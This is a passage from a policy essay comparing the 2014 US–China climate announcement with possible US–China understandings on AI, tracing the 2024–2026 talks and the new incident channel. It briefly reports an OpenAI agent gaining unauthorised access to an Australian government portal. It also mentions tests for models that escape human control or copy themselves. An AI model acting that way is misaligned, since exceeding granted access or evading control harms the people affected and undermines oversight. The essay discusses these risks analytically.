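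Many participants praised the French hosts. Joanna Lewis, an expert on Chinese energy, wrote during the final days that the negotiations were "being masterfully orchestrated (so far)". The political scientist Milkoreit (2019), in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, accepts that good management helped, but points out that a conference president has to stay neutral between the parties' proposals. Skilful chairing may therefore explain why governments reached an agreement, but not why they settled on these terms. European leadership doesn't readily explain the terms either, since the EU abandoned the binding targets that would have shown its influence.

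Lewis was writing in a ChinaFile discussion in which the journalist Isabel Hilton gave a much less flattering picture of China. Writing from the conference, Hilton reported anxiety that China's positions were inflexible, and said China had sometimes sided with Saudi Arabia against the 1.5°C limit. Li Shuo, another contributor, thought this might be an oversimplification. He expected the final deal to bear "a strong U.S.-China mark" on many issues, because the joint statements had given new guidance on how to differentiate between countries.

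In the same discussion, Zhongxiang Zhang argued that China had little left to give in Paris because it had made its large concession a year early. In his view, if China had offered less in 2014 and raised its offer in the closing hours of the Paris talks, the result would have been much the same and China would have looked flexible. An early pledge may encourage other governments, but the government that makes it has less to offer later.

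### What scholars have found about leadership

Eckersley's study is the closest examination of the two countries' roles. She attended the conferences at Durban, Doha, Lima and Paris, and followed the provisions on national targets from the parties' submissions to the final text. She then applied three tests of leadership. A leader had to have unusual influence on the result, work for a purpose that others shared, and win their consent without coercion. She judges that the United States passed all three, although she calls its leadership "transactional", meaning that it put together acceptable compromises without changing many minds. She considers China mostly a "defensive co-operator", with some important moments of shared leadership.

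Eckersley thinks the outline of the agreement was clear by early 2015, and that the United States had largely shaped it with allies such as Japan, Canada and Australia. Governments had already accepted the principle of self-chosen targets at Warsaw, so she describes the joint announcement as an attempt to galvanise the negotiations. Sceptics can cite these points, but she also says that the announcement gave the talks "a considerable boost" and brought a "much needed rapprochement" over differentiated responsibilities. She plays down China's leadership over the whole period rather than the effect of this one announcement.

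She finds support in surveys by Charles Parker and Christer Karlsson, published in 2018. Their team collected 3,661 completed questionnaires at eight successive climate conferences from 2008 to 2015. The team asked respondents which countries, groups or organisations had "a leading role" in the negotiations, and let them name as many as they liked. About 42 per cent of respondents were government delegates, and the rest were observers such as researchers and campaigners.

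In 2008, under George W. Bush, 19 per cent of delegates named the United States as a leader, against 58 per cent for the EU and 50 per cent for China. The American figure doubled to 38 per cent by Warsaw in 2013, then rose to 46 per cent at Lima and about 48 per cent in Paris, where China had 46 per cent and the EU came third. Delegates evidently did not think that any one country or pair of countries was in charge.

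These numbers are weak evidence of the announcement's effect. The American rise began before it, and the increase at Lima also followed the Clean Power Plan and the pledge to the Green Climate Fund. China's figure in Paris was no higher than in 2008, which fits Eckersley's view that the announcement did not change China's role very much. The question also measures reputation, and a delegate who names China as having a leading role may be thinking of its skill at obstruction. No such survey can show how the agreement would have differed if a given country had behaved differently.

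Milkoreit comes closer to a causal argument by asking why governments in 2015 accepted a system much like the one they had rejected at Copenhagen in 2009. She begins with Robert Putnam's idea of a two-level game, in which a president who negotiates abroad also has to satisfy people at home. In this case that meant the Senate, which would not approve new legal obligations. Bill Clinton had agreed to a treaty that other governments wanted and the Senate did not. Obama avoided the Senate by proposing targets without legal force, but in 2009 he could not persuade other governments to accept them.

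Obama's domestic constraints and his basic proposal were the same on both occasions, so they cannot explain the different results. Milkoreit finds three things that had changed: the United States had built up cooperation with China, had helped develop the rules for reviewing targets, and had enough climate policy at home to make its promises believable.

Milkoreit explains why cooperation with China mattered so much by using a concept from the political scientist Duncan Snidal. States often hesitate to contribute to something that benefits everyone, because others can enjoy it without contributing. But if a few large states can produce enough of the benefit themselves, each may gain on balance even if the rest do nothing. Snidal calls the smallest such group the k-group, where k is the number of states it needs. For climate, Milkoreit uses a rough threshold of 55 per cent of global emissions,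 borrowed from Kyoto's rules on entry into force. By her figures, China produced 25 per cent in 2015, the United States 13, the EU 10 and India 7, for a total of exactly 55. Russia and Japan together could have replaced India.

She concludes that a deal between the United States and China could never have been enough, because they had 38 per cent of emissions between them and needed the EU and at least one other large emitter. But she also argues that without Chinese support for pledge and review "the PA [Paris Agreement] would not exist". This makes the American submissions of 2013 look less decisive, since the idea in them had already failed once.

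The weak point in her argument is that Chinese support for voluntary targets was not new in 2014, since China had helped to write the failed Copenhagen text. Eckersley suggests a better contrast. In 2009 a few large emitters wrote a text in private and presented it to everyone else, whereas in 2014 two of them announced their own plans and left the agreement to the full conference.

### Whether the pledges changed what the two countries did

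China had strong reasons of its own to slow the growth of its emissions. Its cities had dangerous smog, it worried about energy security, and its leaders wanted the economy to depend less on heavy industry. Alex Wang of UCLA, who took part in the same discussion as Hilton, thought such concerns were the main cause of the government's new interest in the environment. China's coal use had already fallen in 2014. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Was the U.S.-China Climate Deal Worth the Wait?*, written just after the announcement, said that in both countries the domestic work came first and the two governments then recorded it in a joint text.

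International diplomacy may also have had some influence on China's domestic policy. Eckersley cites Gallagher and Xuan's view that an international agreement would help China's central government push through economic reforms at home. If that is right, the government wanted the pledge partly because others in China would find it hard to ignore.

Critics argued in 2014 that the targets merely described where emissions were already heading. Murray wrote in *Seven key lessons from the US-China Climate Pact* that a Chinese peak in 2030 was "pretty much in line" with the slowing growth of recent years. American emissions were already falling. The United States reported in a 2013 submission that its carbon emissions in 2012 had been the lowest in two decades, and Milkoreit names the replacement of coal by cheap natural gas as a major reason for the decline before Paris.

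Experts disagreed about when China's emissions would peak on existing trends. Zhang calculated that if China kept cutting the carbon intensity of its economy by about 3 per cent a year, in line with its Copenhagen pledge, emissions would not peak until 2040. On that basis, the new pledge brought the peak forward by at least a decade. One ChinaFile contributor placed 2030 on the earlier side of recent modelling. The new pledge was certainly stronger than the old one. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), projections from two energy agencies implied that cutting carbon intensity by 45 per cent by 2020 would leave China's emissions at, or only slightly below, the level expected without any target.

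The outcome supports the view that the peaking date was easy to meet. Mazzocco and Seligsohn's *Assessing China's New Climate Commitments* reports that by 2025 it was widely believed that China's emissions had peaked or would do so that year. That would be about five years early. The energy goal also looks easy in hindsight. In 2014 the White House estimated that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity by 2030. Good Authority's *China updates its climate commitments in disappointing fashion* put China's wind and solar capacity alone at around 1,400 gigawatts in 2025. China has clearly built much more than the Americans thought the goal required, though the share of energy use this capacity supplies also depends on how fast demand grows.

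A country can beat a target because it worked hard or because the target was weak. John Podesta, who negotiated the 2014 deal, seems to lean towards the weak-target explanation. When China promised in September 2025 to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent by 2035, he said it was taking its "strategy of under-promising to a new art form" (Axios, *China offers sign of climate diplomacy's new landscape*, 2025). The peak in China's emissions is also not quite certain yet. Kate Logan of the Asia Society pointed out in the same article that China had still not named a peak year, which leaves room for emissions to rise again before 2030.

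The American target was harder, as it meant roughly doubling the pace of cuts, and the United States appears to have missed it. By most estimates its emissions in 2024 were about a fifth below the 2005 level, so reaching even the lower end of the target would have required a fall of 7 or 8 per cent in a single year.

The power sector did much better at cutting emissions than the country as a whole. The Clean Power Plan was meant to cut the sector's emissions by 32 per cent by 2030, and Reason's *New U.S.-China Climate Deal* reports that they were already 36 per cent lower in 2022. Yet the plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016. Cheaper gas and renewable power caused most of the reduction.

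China is on course to keep a pledge that was fairly close to its own plans, while the United States missed one that required a sharp change. The sceptics have a strong case, because there is little sign that the announcement itself moved either country's emissions far from what prices and domestic politics would have produced. Defenders can reply that the announcement was meant to help bring about an agreement among all countries, and that it could do so as long as other governments believed the pledges in 2015.

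### Paris without the announcement

If Obama and Xi had said nothing new about climate change when they met in Beijing in November 2014, both countries would probably still have published their targets a few months later. Countries had already agreed at Warsaw on a timetable for submitting them, and the *U.S. Submission* (2014) that September urged every country to prepare its contribution. Chinese officials had told Stern and Podesta in July that a deal might be possible in 2015. The United States filed its target on 31 March 2015 and China filed its own on 30 June, so the announcement made the American target public four and a half months early and the Chinese one seven and a half.

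A delay of that length seems unlikely to have prevented the Paris Agreement. Governments had a deadline and an agreed form for their targets, and after Copenhagen they badly wanted to avoid another public failure. China could also have influenced others without an American partner. Xi made a unilateral promise in 2020 that China would be carbon neutral by 2060, and Good Authority credits it with starting "a cascade of other pledges".

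Christiana Figueres, the UN's climate chief at the time, made the strongest statement against this view. Beijing Review (2014), a Chinese state magazine, reported her as saying that the joint announcement could not solve climate change alone, but that a solution would be impossible without it. She knew the negotiations as well as anyone, but she was also trying to encourage governments in the middle of them. She was also speaking about climate change as a whole, a much larger problem than reaching an agreement in Paris.

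It is easier to imagine that the agreement would have come later without the announcement, which supplied the wording that ended the deadlock at Lima. If governments had left Lima without a decision, they would have had less than a year to recover before Paris. But the Americans had been offering similar wording since February, so the Lima talks would probably have succeeded anyway.

The evidence best supports a third possibility, that without the announcement countries would still have reached an agreement in December 2015 with the same basic design but a weaker break with the firewall. They would still have chosen their own targets. But the Warsaw decision had left open whether developing countries would have the same basic duties as developed ones to submit targets and report on them. China's negotiators had publicly opposed common duties in 2013, and their bloc opposed them again at Lima,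 so the announcement, in which Xi accepted the qualified principle and promised to limit China's total emissions, was valuable to anyone arguing for common rules. Without it, developing countries that wanted to keep the old division would have had the world's largest emitter more firmly on their side, and the final text might have kept more of Annex I.

This answer changes if the other cooperation between the United States and China is removed as well. Between 2013 and 2016 the two governments also ran a joint working group, issued two further presidential statements and joined the agreement on the same day. Obama and Xi spoke by telephone while their delegations were negotiating in Paris. Milkoreit's arithmetic suggests that other governments would have seen little point in an agreement if none of this had happened and the two countries had opposed each other as they had in the 1990s. The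 choice would then have been between a much later agreement and one that, like Kyoto, left out a large part of the world's emissions.

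## The view that an understanding on AI could work the same way

The United States and China produced 38 per cent of the world's emissions in 2015, so according to Milkoreit they needed the EU and at least one other large emitter to make a climate deal worthwhile. Their position in AI is much stronger, because American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). If an understanding between the two governments helped to bring about an agreement on emissions, a similar understanding might do even more to bring about one on AI.

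### Who makes the comparison

Writers on AI tend to compare it with the UN climate talks in general rather than with the joint announcement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University comes closest to the 2014 model, in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*. Sun cites climate as a field where past cooperation between the two countries "has had global effects", and applies the same logic to AI and nuclear weapons. Both governments have said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun wants them to take that principle to the other nuclear states, so a bilateral understanding would come before a wider one, as it did before Paris. But the essay doesn't mention the joint announcement or explain how climate cooperation had its effects.

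Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, compares the international AI summits with the COPs and draws lessons mostly from the COPs' failures. He thinks Kyoto's negotiators misjudged what American politicians would ratify. He also wants governments to start on a binding AI agreement soon, because the climate talks needed 21 yearly conferences to produce the Paris Agreement. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more favorable to the Paris model, because letting countries set their own targets probably persuaded more of them to join. It treats past US–China collaboration on AI as a hopeful sign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds both a model and a warning in climate policy, and its main example of success is the Montreal Protocol.

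Many others want the two governments to talk about AI but base their arguments on security. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, starts from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) appeals to Donald Trump's wish to be remembered as a peacemaker. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, supported putting AI on the agenda of the May 2026 Beijing summit because of what current models can do. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) argues that neither country can deal with the risks alone.

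Two governments might have good reason to warn each other about dangerous models even if no other country followed them, so the case for talks doesn't depend on the climate precedent. The precedent matters only for the further claim that an understanding between them would make a wider agreement more likely or change its form.

### The argument for a repeat of 2014

The strongest argument for that claim combines points from several of these writers:

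1. American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, so two governments could restrain most of it.
2. Each government cites the other as a reason not to slow down or accept limits.
3. If both announced limits together, neither could use that reason so easily, and neither would need a treaty.
4. Other governments could then adopt the same terms.

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), by University of Kansas student Charlie Andrade, puts the most emphasis on the small number of AI companies. The essay was a runner-up in China Focus' yearly contest. Andrade argues that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to pull American firms out of China because there were too many firms with too many ways around the rules. About 50,000 exporters were involved in the trade that American controls tried to restrict in 2019. By contrast, he counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier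 of AI across both countries, and governments can summon their chief executives by name.

An American president may find it easier to carry out a pledge on AI than one on climate. Obama's climate target depended on power stations, cars and factories across the country, and the Supreme Court suspended his main regulation before it took effect. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the AI company Anthropic released a frontier model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, received an export control order from the American government on 12 June, and withdrew the model from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but the episode suggests that a president could carry out a pledge on AI without waiting for Congress.

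Andrade thinks the advantage is temporary. Chinese companies already sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and many publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can stop a company from releasing the next model, but it can't recall one that people have already copied.

The claim that each side uses the other as an excuse is well supported in the case of the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes him in its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Bessent's reasoning closely resembles what Gallagher called the "suicide pact" on climate.

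The report cites a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks. In it, CCTV argued that the United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. This makes Chinese restraint conditional on American restraint, though it isn't quite a refusal to act first.

But rivalry hasn't stopped either government from regulating. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's AI rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world. According to the Center for American Progress, the United States has had a secret de facto licensing system for frontier models since mid-2026. Rivalry seems to matter most as an excuse for not slowing the development of more capable models. A joint announcement about testing would be fairly easy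 to agree on, but it would only weaken an excuse for not regulating that neither government relies on much. An announcement about the pace of development would directly address the excuse for not slowing down, and for that reason would be much harder to get.

### Pledges without a treaty

The closest parallel to the joint announcement so far is a sentence Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, point out that neither president made his commitment depend on the other's. Each thought the restraint wise for his own reasons and said so when they met. The two sides negotiated the "timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy".

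That describes parallel pledges very well, and it would fit the 2014 text too, but the negotiations behind the two statements seem to have been different. In 2014 each country's target depended on the other's until the presidents announced them. If Brookings' reading of 2024 is right, neither government had to give up anything, because each would have kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons anyway, and so the statement can't have removed an excuse for doing otherwise.

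The 2024 statement shows that two rivals can make parallel pledges about AI, but gives little evidence that such pledges change behaviour. Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, this time on keeping humans involved in major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

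MacCarthy and Schonander favor the 2024 model because it is modest. They want the two governments to exchange information without bargaining, and advise them not to seek a treaty or even shared norms. People who hope for an AI agreement like the Paris Agreement can use their account of 2024, but their conclusions don't support that goal.

### How other countries might follow

Sun's plan for the nuclear states is the simplest, because the principle already exists and only a few governments would have to accept it. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun makes the looser suggestion that US–China dialogue on topics such as education and retraining could give other countries "reference points".

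*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a path much like that of 2014 to 2015. It would begin with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese heads of state rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Other relevant states would join in later stages. The paper presents this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and draws on the method of earlier confidence-building measures and agreements.

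MacCarthy and Schonander imagine a slower process, in which regular contact between American and Chinese officials might grow into a network of regulators from many countries. They want any such forum to stay out of regulation.

Other governments may also dislike terms that two countries have written for them. At a conference in Shanghai in October 2026, Yang Bin of Tsinghua University said that AI governance must extend beyond China and the United States. *Beyond political cycles* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Yang also said countries in the Global South want wider access to the technology and worry that a few companies and countries control it. The 2014 announcement avoided some of this resentment because the two presidents set targets only for their own countries.

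### What the current proposals ask for

The Center for American Progress published its report shortly before a planned US–China meeting on AI in September 2026. Its authors wanted the two governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed of AI development, and proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
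- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing

Later that month the governments did agree on an incident channel, which is close to the red phone. The presidential statement would look most like the joint announcement, but the report asks only for shared concern and further talks, with no target for either country. The report is bolder on research, arguing that the United States might gain from publishing safety research even if China published nothing, since Chinese companies could build the methods into models that people use everywhere. A US pledge to publish would therefore be worth keeping even without a matching one from China.

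Sheehan's proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", focuses on testing. American and Chinese experts would share ways of finding out whether a model can design a new pathogen or deliberately escape human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better models, so he suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. He would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for American chips.

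Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. He thinks that in a long technical conversation, officials can learn a good deal about whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which might reduce the fear that the other country is racing ahead without precautions. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, and expects each government to act from its own interests "regardless of what the other does". If so, an AI announcement would mostly make policy visible, which is useful, but less than defenders of the 2014 announcement claim for it.

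Andrade asks for more, including a channel for reporting incidents that involve AI in military command systems and common technical standards written through an existing international committee. He also proposes three red lines: no AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Developers would test each frontier model against these limits before releasing it, and the two countries' AI safety bodies would jointly define the terms.

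Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote and disagree with, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. His proposal comes closest to an exchange of real targets. Most of the other proposals ask the governments to share information, which the two countries were already doing on climate before anyone suggested a joint announcement.

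### Common ground on paper

In 2014 American and Chinese officials at least agreed on what a tonne of carbon dioxide was. To find out how much the two countries agree about AI, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 44 policy and company documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) in the original languages for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They collected the documents in April 2024, picked out 430 passages line by line, and sorted them by the risk or type of regulation each one discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each topic and discussed any disagreements.

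| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Fragility in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
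| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most on ordinary product safety. A frontier AI announcement would mostly concern dangerous capabilities, where the overlap is only moderate. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological weapons, but American officials ask how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet, while a Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a form of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of one Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Chinese sources also contained much less about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

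The results are also old by the standards of AI policy. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The researchers caution that talks would not necessarily be most valuable where the two countries already agree. Still, their first recommendation holds up well. They suggested that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors, and Bessent's agenda for the 2026 talks reportedly included the second of these.

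An understanding on AI could also build on some existing contact between American and Chinese scientists. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), researchers from the two countries collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, although Americans without foreign co-authors do most of the work on AI safety.

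### The 2014 announcement, element by element

An AI announcement modeled on the 2014 one would need four things. The pledges in the table are invented, but each is a plausible extension of what the country making it already does.

| Element | In 2014 | In an AI announcement | Is there a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint timing | Obama and Xi announced their targets together in Beijing | The two presidents announce their pledges at a summit | Yes |
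| Self-chosen targets of different types | An American cut by 2025; a Chinese peak around 2030 | The United States pledges government tests before any frontier model goes on sale; China pledges tests before any company publishes an advanced open-weight model | Partly: there is no common unit |
| A shared phrase | "in light of different national circumstances" | "human control" or "genuine security threat" | Partly: no wider text is waiting for it |
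| A named forum and deadline | A UN climate agreement in 2015 | None | No |

Joint timing is the easy part, since leaders have already used summits for statements on AI in 2024 and 2026.

Different types of pledge would suit the two countries' AI industries. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers, while almost all Chinese models are open source. China already makes companies register and test models, and the American government has begun to control releases. Each government could therefore promise something close to its existing policy, as both largely did in 2014. Dialogue Earth reports that the diplomats behind the 2014 announcement took care to present it as a win for both countries, with China able to show off its air-pollution reforms. An AI announcement could likewise let China show off its AI regulation. The United States would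 first have to publish its rules, because nobody can judge a pledge to follow a secret framework.

A pledge like this on AI would be much harder to measure than one on emissions. Anyone could work out what cutting emissions to 26 per cent below their 2005 level meant. The meaning of a pledge to test models for dangerous capabilities depends on what the tests require, and the two countries don't yet test for quite the same things. The closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon is the computation used to train a model. Biden's order required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A threshold like this identifies the models that a rule covers, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are or how much restraint a country has shown.

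The governments can coordinate their wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical American and Chinese texts on the talks that the two governments agreed to in September. The most obvious difference is the name of the talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council called an "AI Dialogue".

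Both sides find "human control" the easiest phrase to say, but it settles no argument between them. "Genuine security threat" is more promising. The CCTV post called on the Americans to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition", and the Center for American Progress would base the talks on that distinction. Like "national circumstances", the phrase would let each government sign without giving up its own interpretation. China could keep calling American chip controls competition while the United States called them a matter of security. However, the 2014 phrase was valuable because it addressed the point on which the UN talks were stuck, and no comparable AI text is stuck for lack of a phrase.

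The most serious gap is the lack of a forum and deadline. Obama and Xi could ask other countries to announce targets by early 2015 because the Durban and Warsaw conferences had already settled what to submit and when. Trump and Xi could invite other countries to match their AI pledges, but couldn't say where to send a pledge, what form it should take or which agreement it would contribute to. The Super Intelligence Dialogue sets dates only for its own meetings. Several international bodies discuss AI, but the two presidents would have to choose one and persuade other governments to give it a mandate and a deadline. Climate negotiators had spent three years on that work before the joint announcement.

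## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2024

American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI since 2024, under two American presidents. Most of what they have agreed so far is to keep talking and to warn each other of accidents. The more ambitious claims from November 2026, about guardrails and military AI, come only from the American side.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where US officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met a Chinese team led by a Foreign Ministry official. Neither side had promised a result, and the two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement.

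Both governments described the meeting as constructive. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said its team had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The ministry also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In August the two governments agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", but they did not hold it while Biden was in office.

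Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the main news was that China had joined them.

Biden and Xi did not say whether their principle of human control limits the use of AI in early-warning systems. A president who orders a launch because a computer has detected incoming missiles is formally in control of the decision, but he may have had only minutes to question the warning. The two leaders also set up no way to check that either country follows the principle. Even so, it is the clearest limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing.

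### The reported pact of May 2026

The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. Xi called AI a promising field for cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing formal followed until 2026.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, dated 17 May, does not mention AI, although some reports after the visit described a signed AI "pact". It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, the renewed listing of more than 400 American beef plants, and poultry imports. The White House would be unlikely to have included these and left out an agreement on AI.

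The September announcement also counts against a pact, because the two governments said they were establishing a dialogue on AI and did not mention an earlier agreement. The presidents may well have talked about AI in Beijing, and that may have led to the September talks, but there is no good reason to think they signed anything.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

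Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas the 2026 talks grew out of tariff negotiations. This has probably helped keep AI on the agenda, since Bessent and He meet often and their presidents care about the results. It also means the talks could suffer if the trade truce breaks down.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed, and this time the passages on AI were almost the same. AI is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two countries committed to hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

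The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese list promised it "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Either Xi accepted a name that his own government then ignored, or the White House overstated what he had accepted. Given this discrepancy, it seems unwise to rely on one side's account of anything more complicated.

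The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but the governments have explained very little about it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The published lists also leave out who would staff the channel, how quickly a government would have to send a warning, and what the other would have to do in response.

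A recent case shows why the definition of a reportable incident matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that test the United States could reasonably have told China nothing, because a break-in at an Australian portal doesn't endanger China. It would have had to report the incident under a broader test that covered any frontier model acting outside its operator's control. The narrower test might produce hardly any alerts, while the broader one might produce many, including some that an American company would not want its Chinese competitors to see.

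Journalists have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow was much more specific, listing the cities along the cable's route and the teleprinters at each end. The two governments still took another eight years to agree on which nuclear accidents they had to report to each other immediately. By that standard, the AI channel's vagueness on its first day isn't surprising.

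A working line also does not guarantee that anyone will answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but neither government has said whether military officers would be involved in AI alerts.

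The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs from the summit in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials could make the relationship more durable. The AI items also seem potentially useful, but neither country promised to change how it develops or uses AI.

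### Opposite answers on global governance

Almost as soon as the two governments announced the dialogue, they disagreed publicly about where it should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

On 28 September a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted to keep talking to the United States, but with the UN remaining the main channel for a global system (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva two years earlier.

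The presidents repeated the disagreement in November, at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. When the two met the same day, Xi called on their countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that Xi had argued for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

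Both presidents are therefore willing to deal with each other on AI, but only Xi presents this as part of a wider international effort. That is easy for him because a government can praise the UN's role without saying which limits it would accept on its own companies, and China has not said which it would accept here. Trump's position is more awkward for anyone hoping for a repeat of the Paris Agreement, because he welcomes the bilateral talks but objects to the wider agreement they might lead to.

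### What Bessent expected from the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

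He also made the incident channel slightly clearer. According to the summary of his prepared text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either nation could use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models". This most naturally means that each government would report on models built in its own country. That would be more demanding than a line for questions or complaints, since a government would have to admit that one of its own companies had lost control of something. But "serious" is no better defined than "incident", and seven weeks after the summit Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides were going to establish.

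The speech set out Bessent's own expectations and was not a joint text. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, included his remarks about shared risks and misunderstanding but left out those about model testing and the alerts. This may have been only an editing choice, but Chinese readers did not learn from the report that Bessent expected their government to discuss how it tests models.

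### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The three accounts of what they decided about AI do not match.

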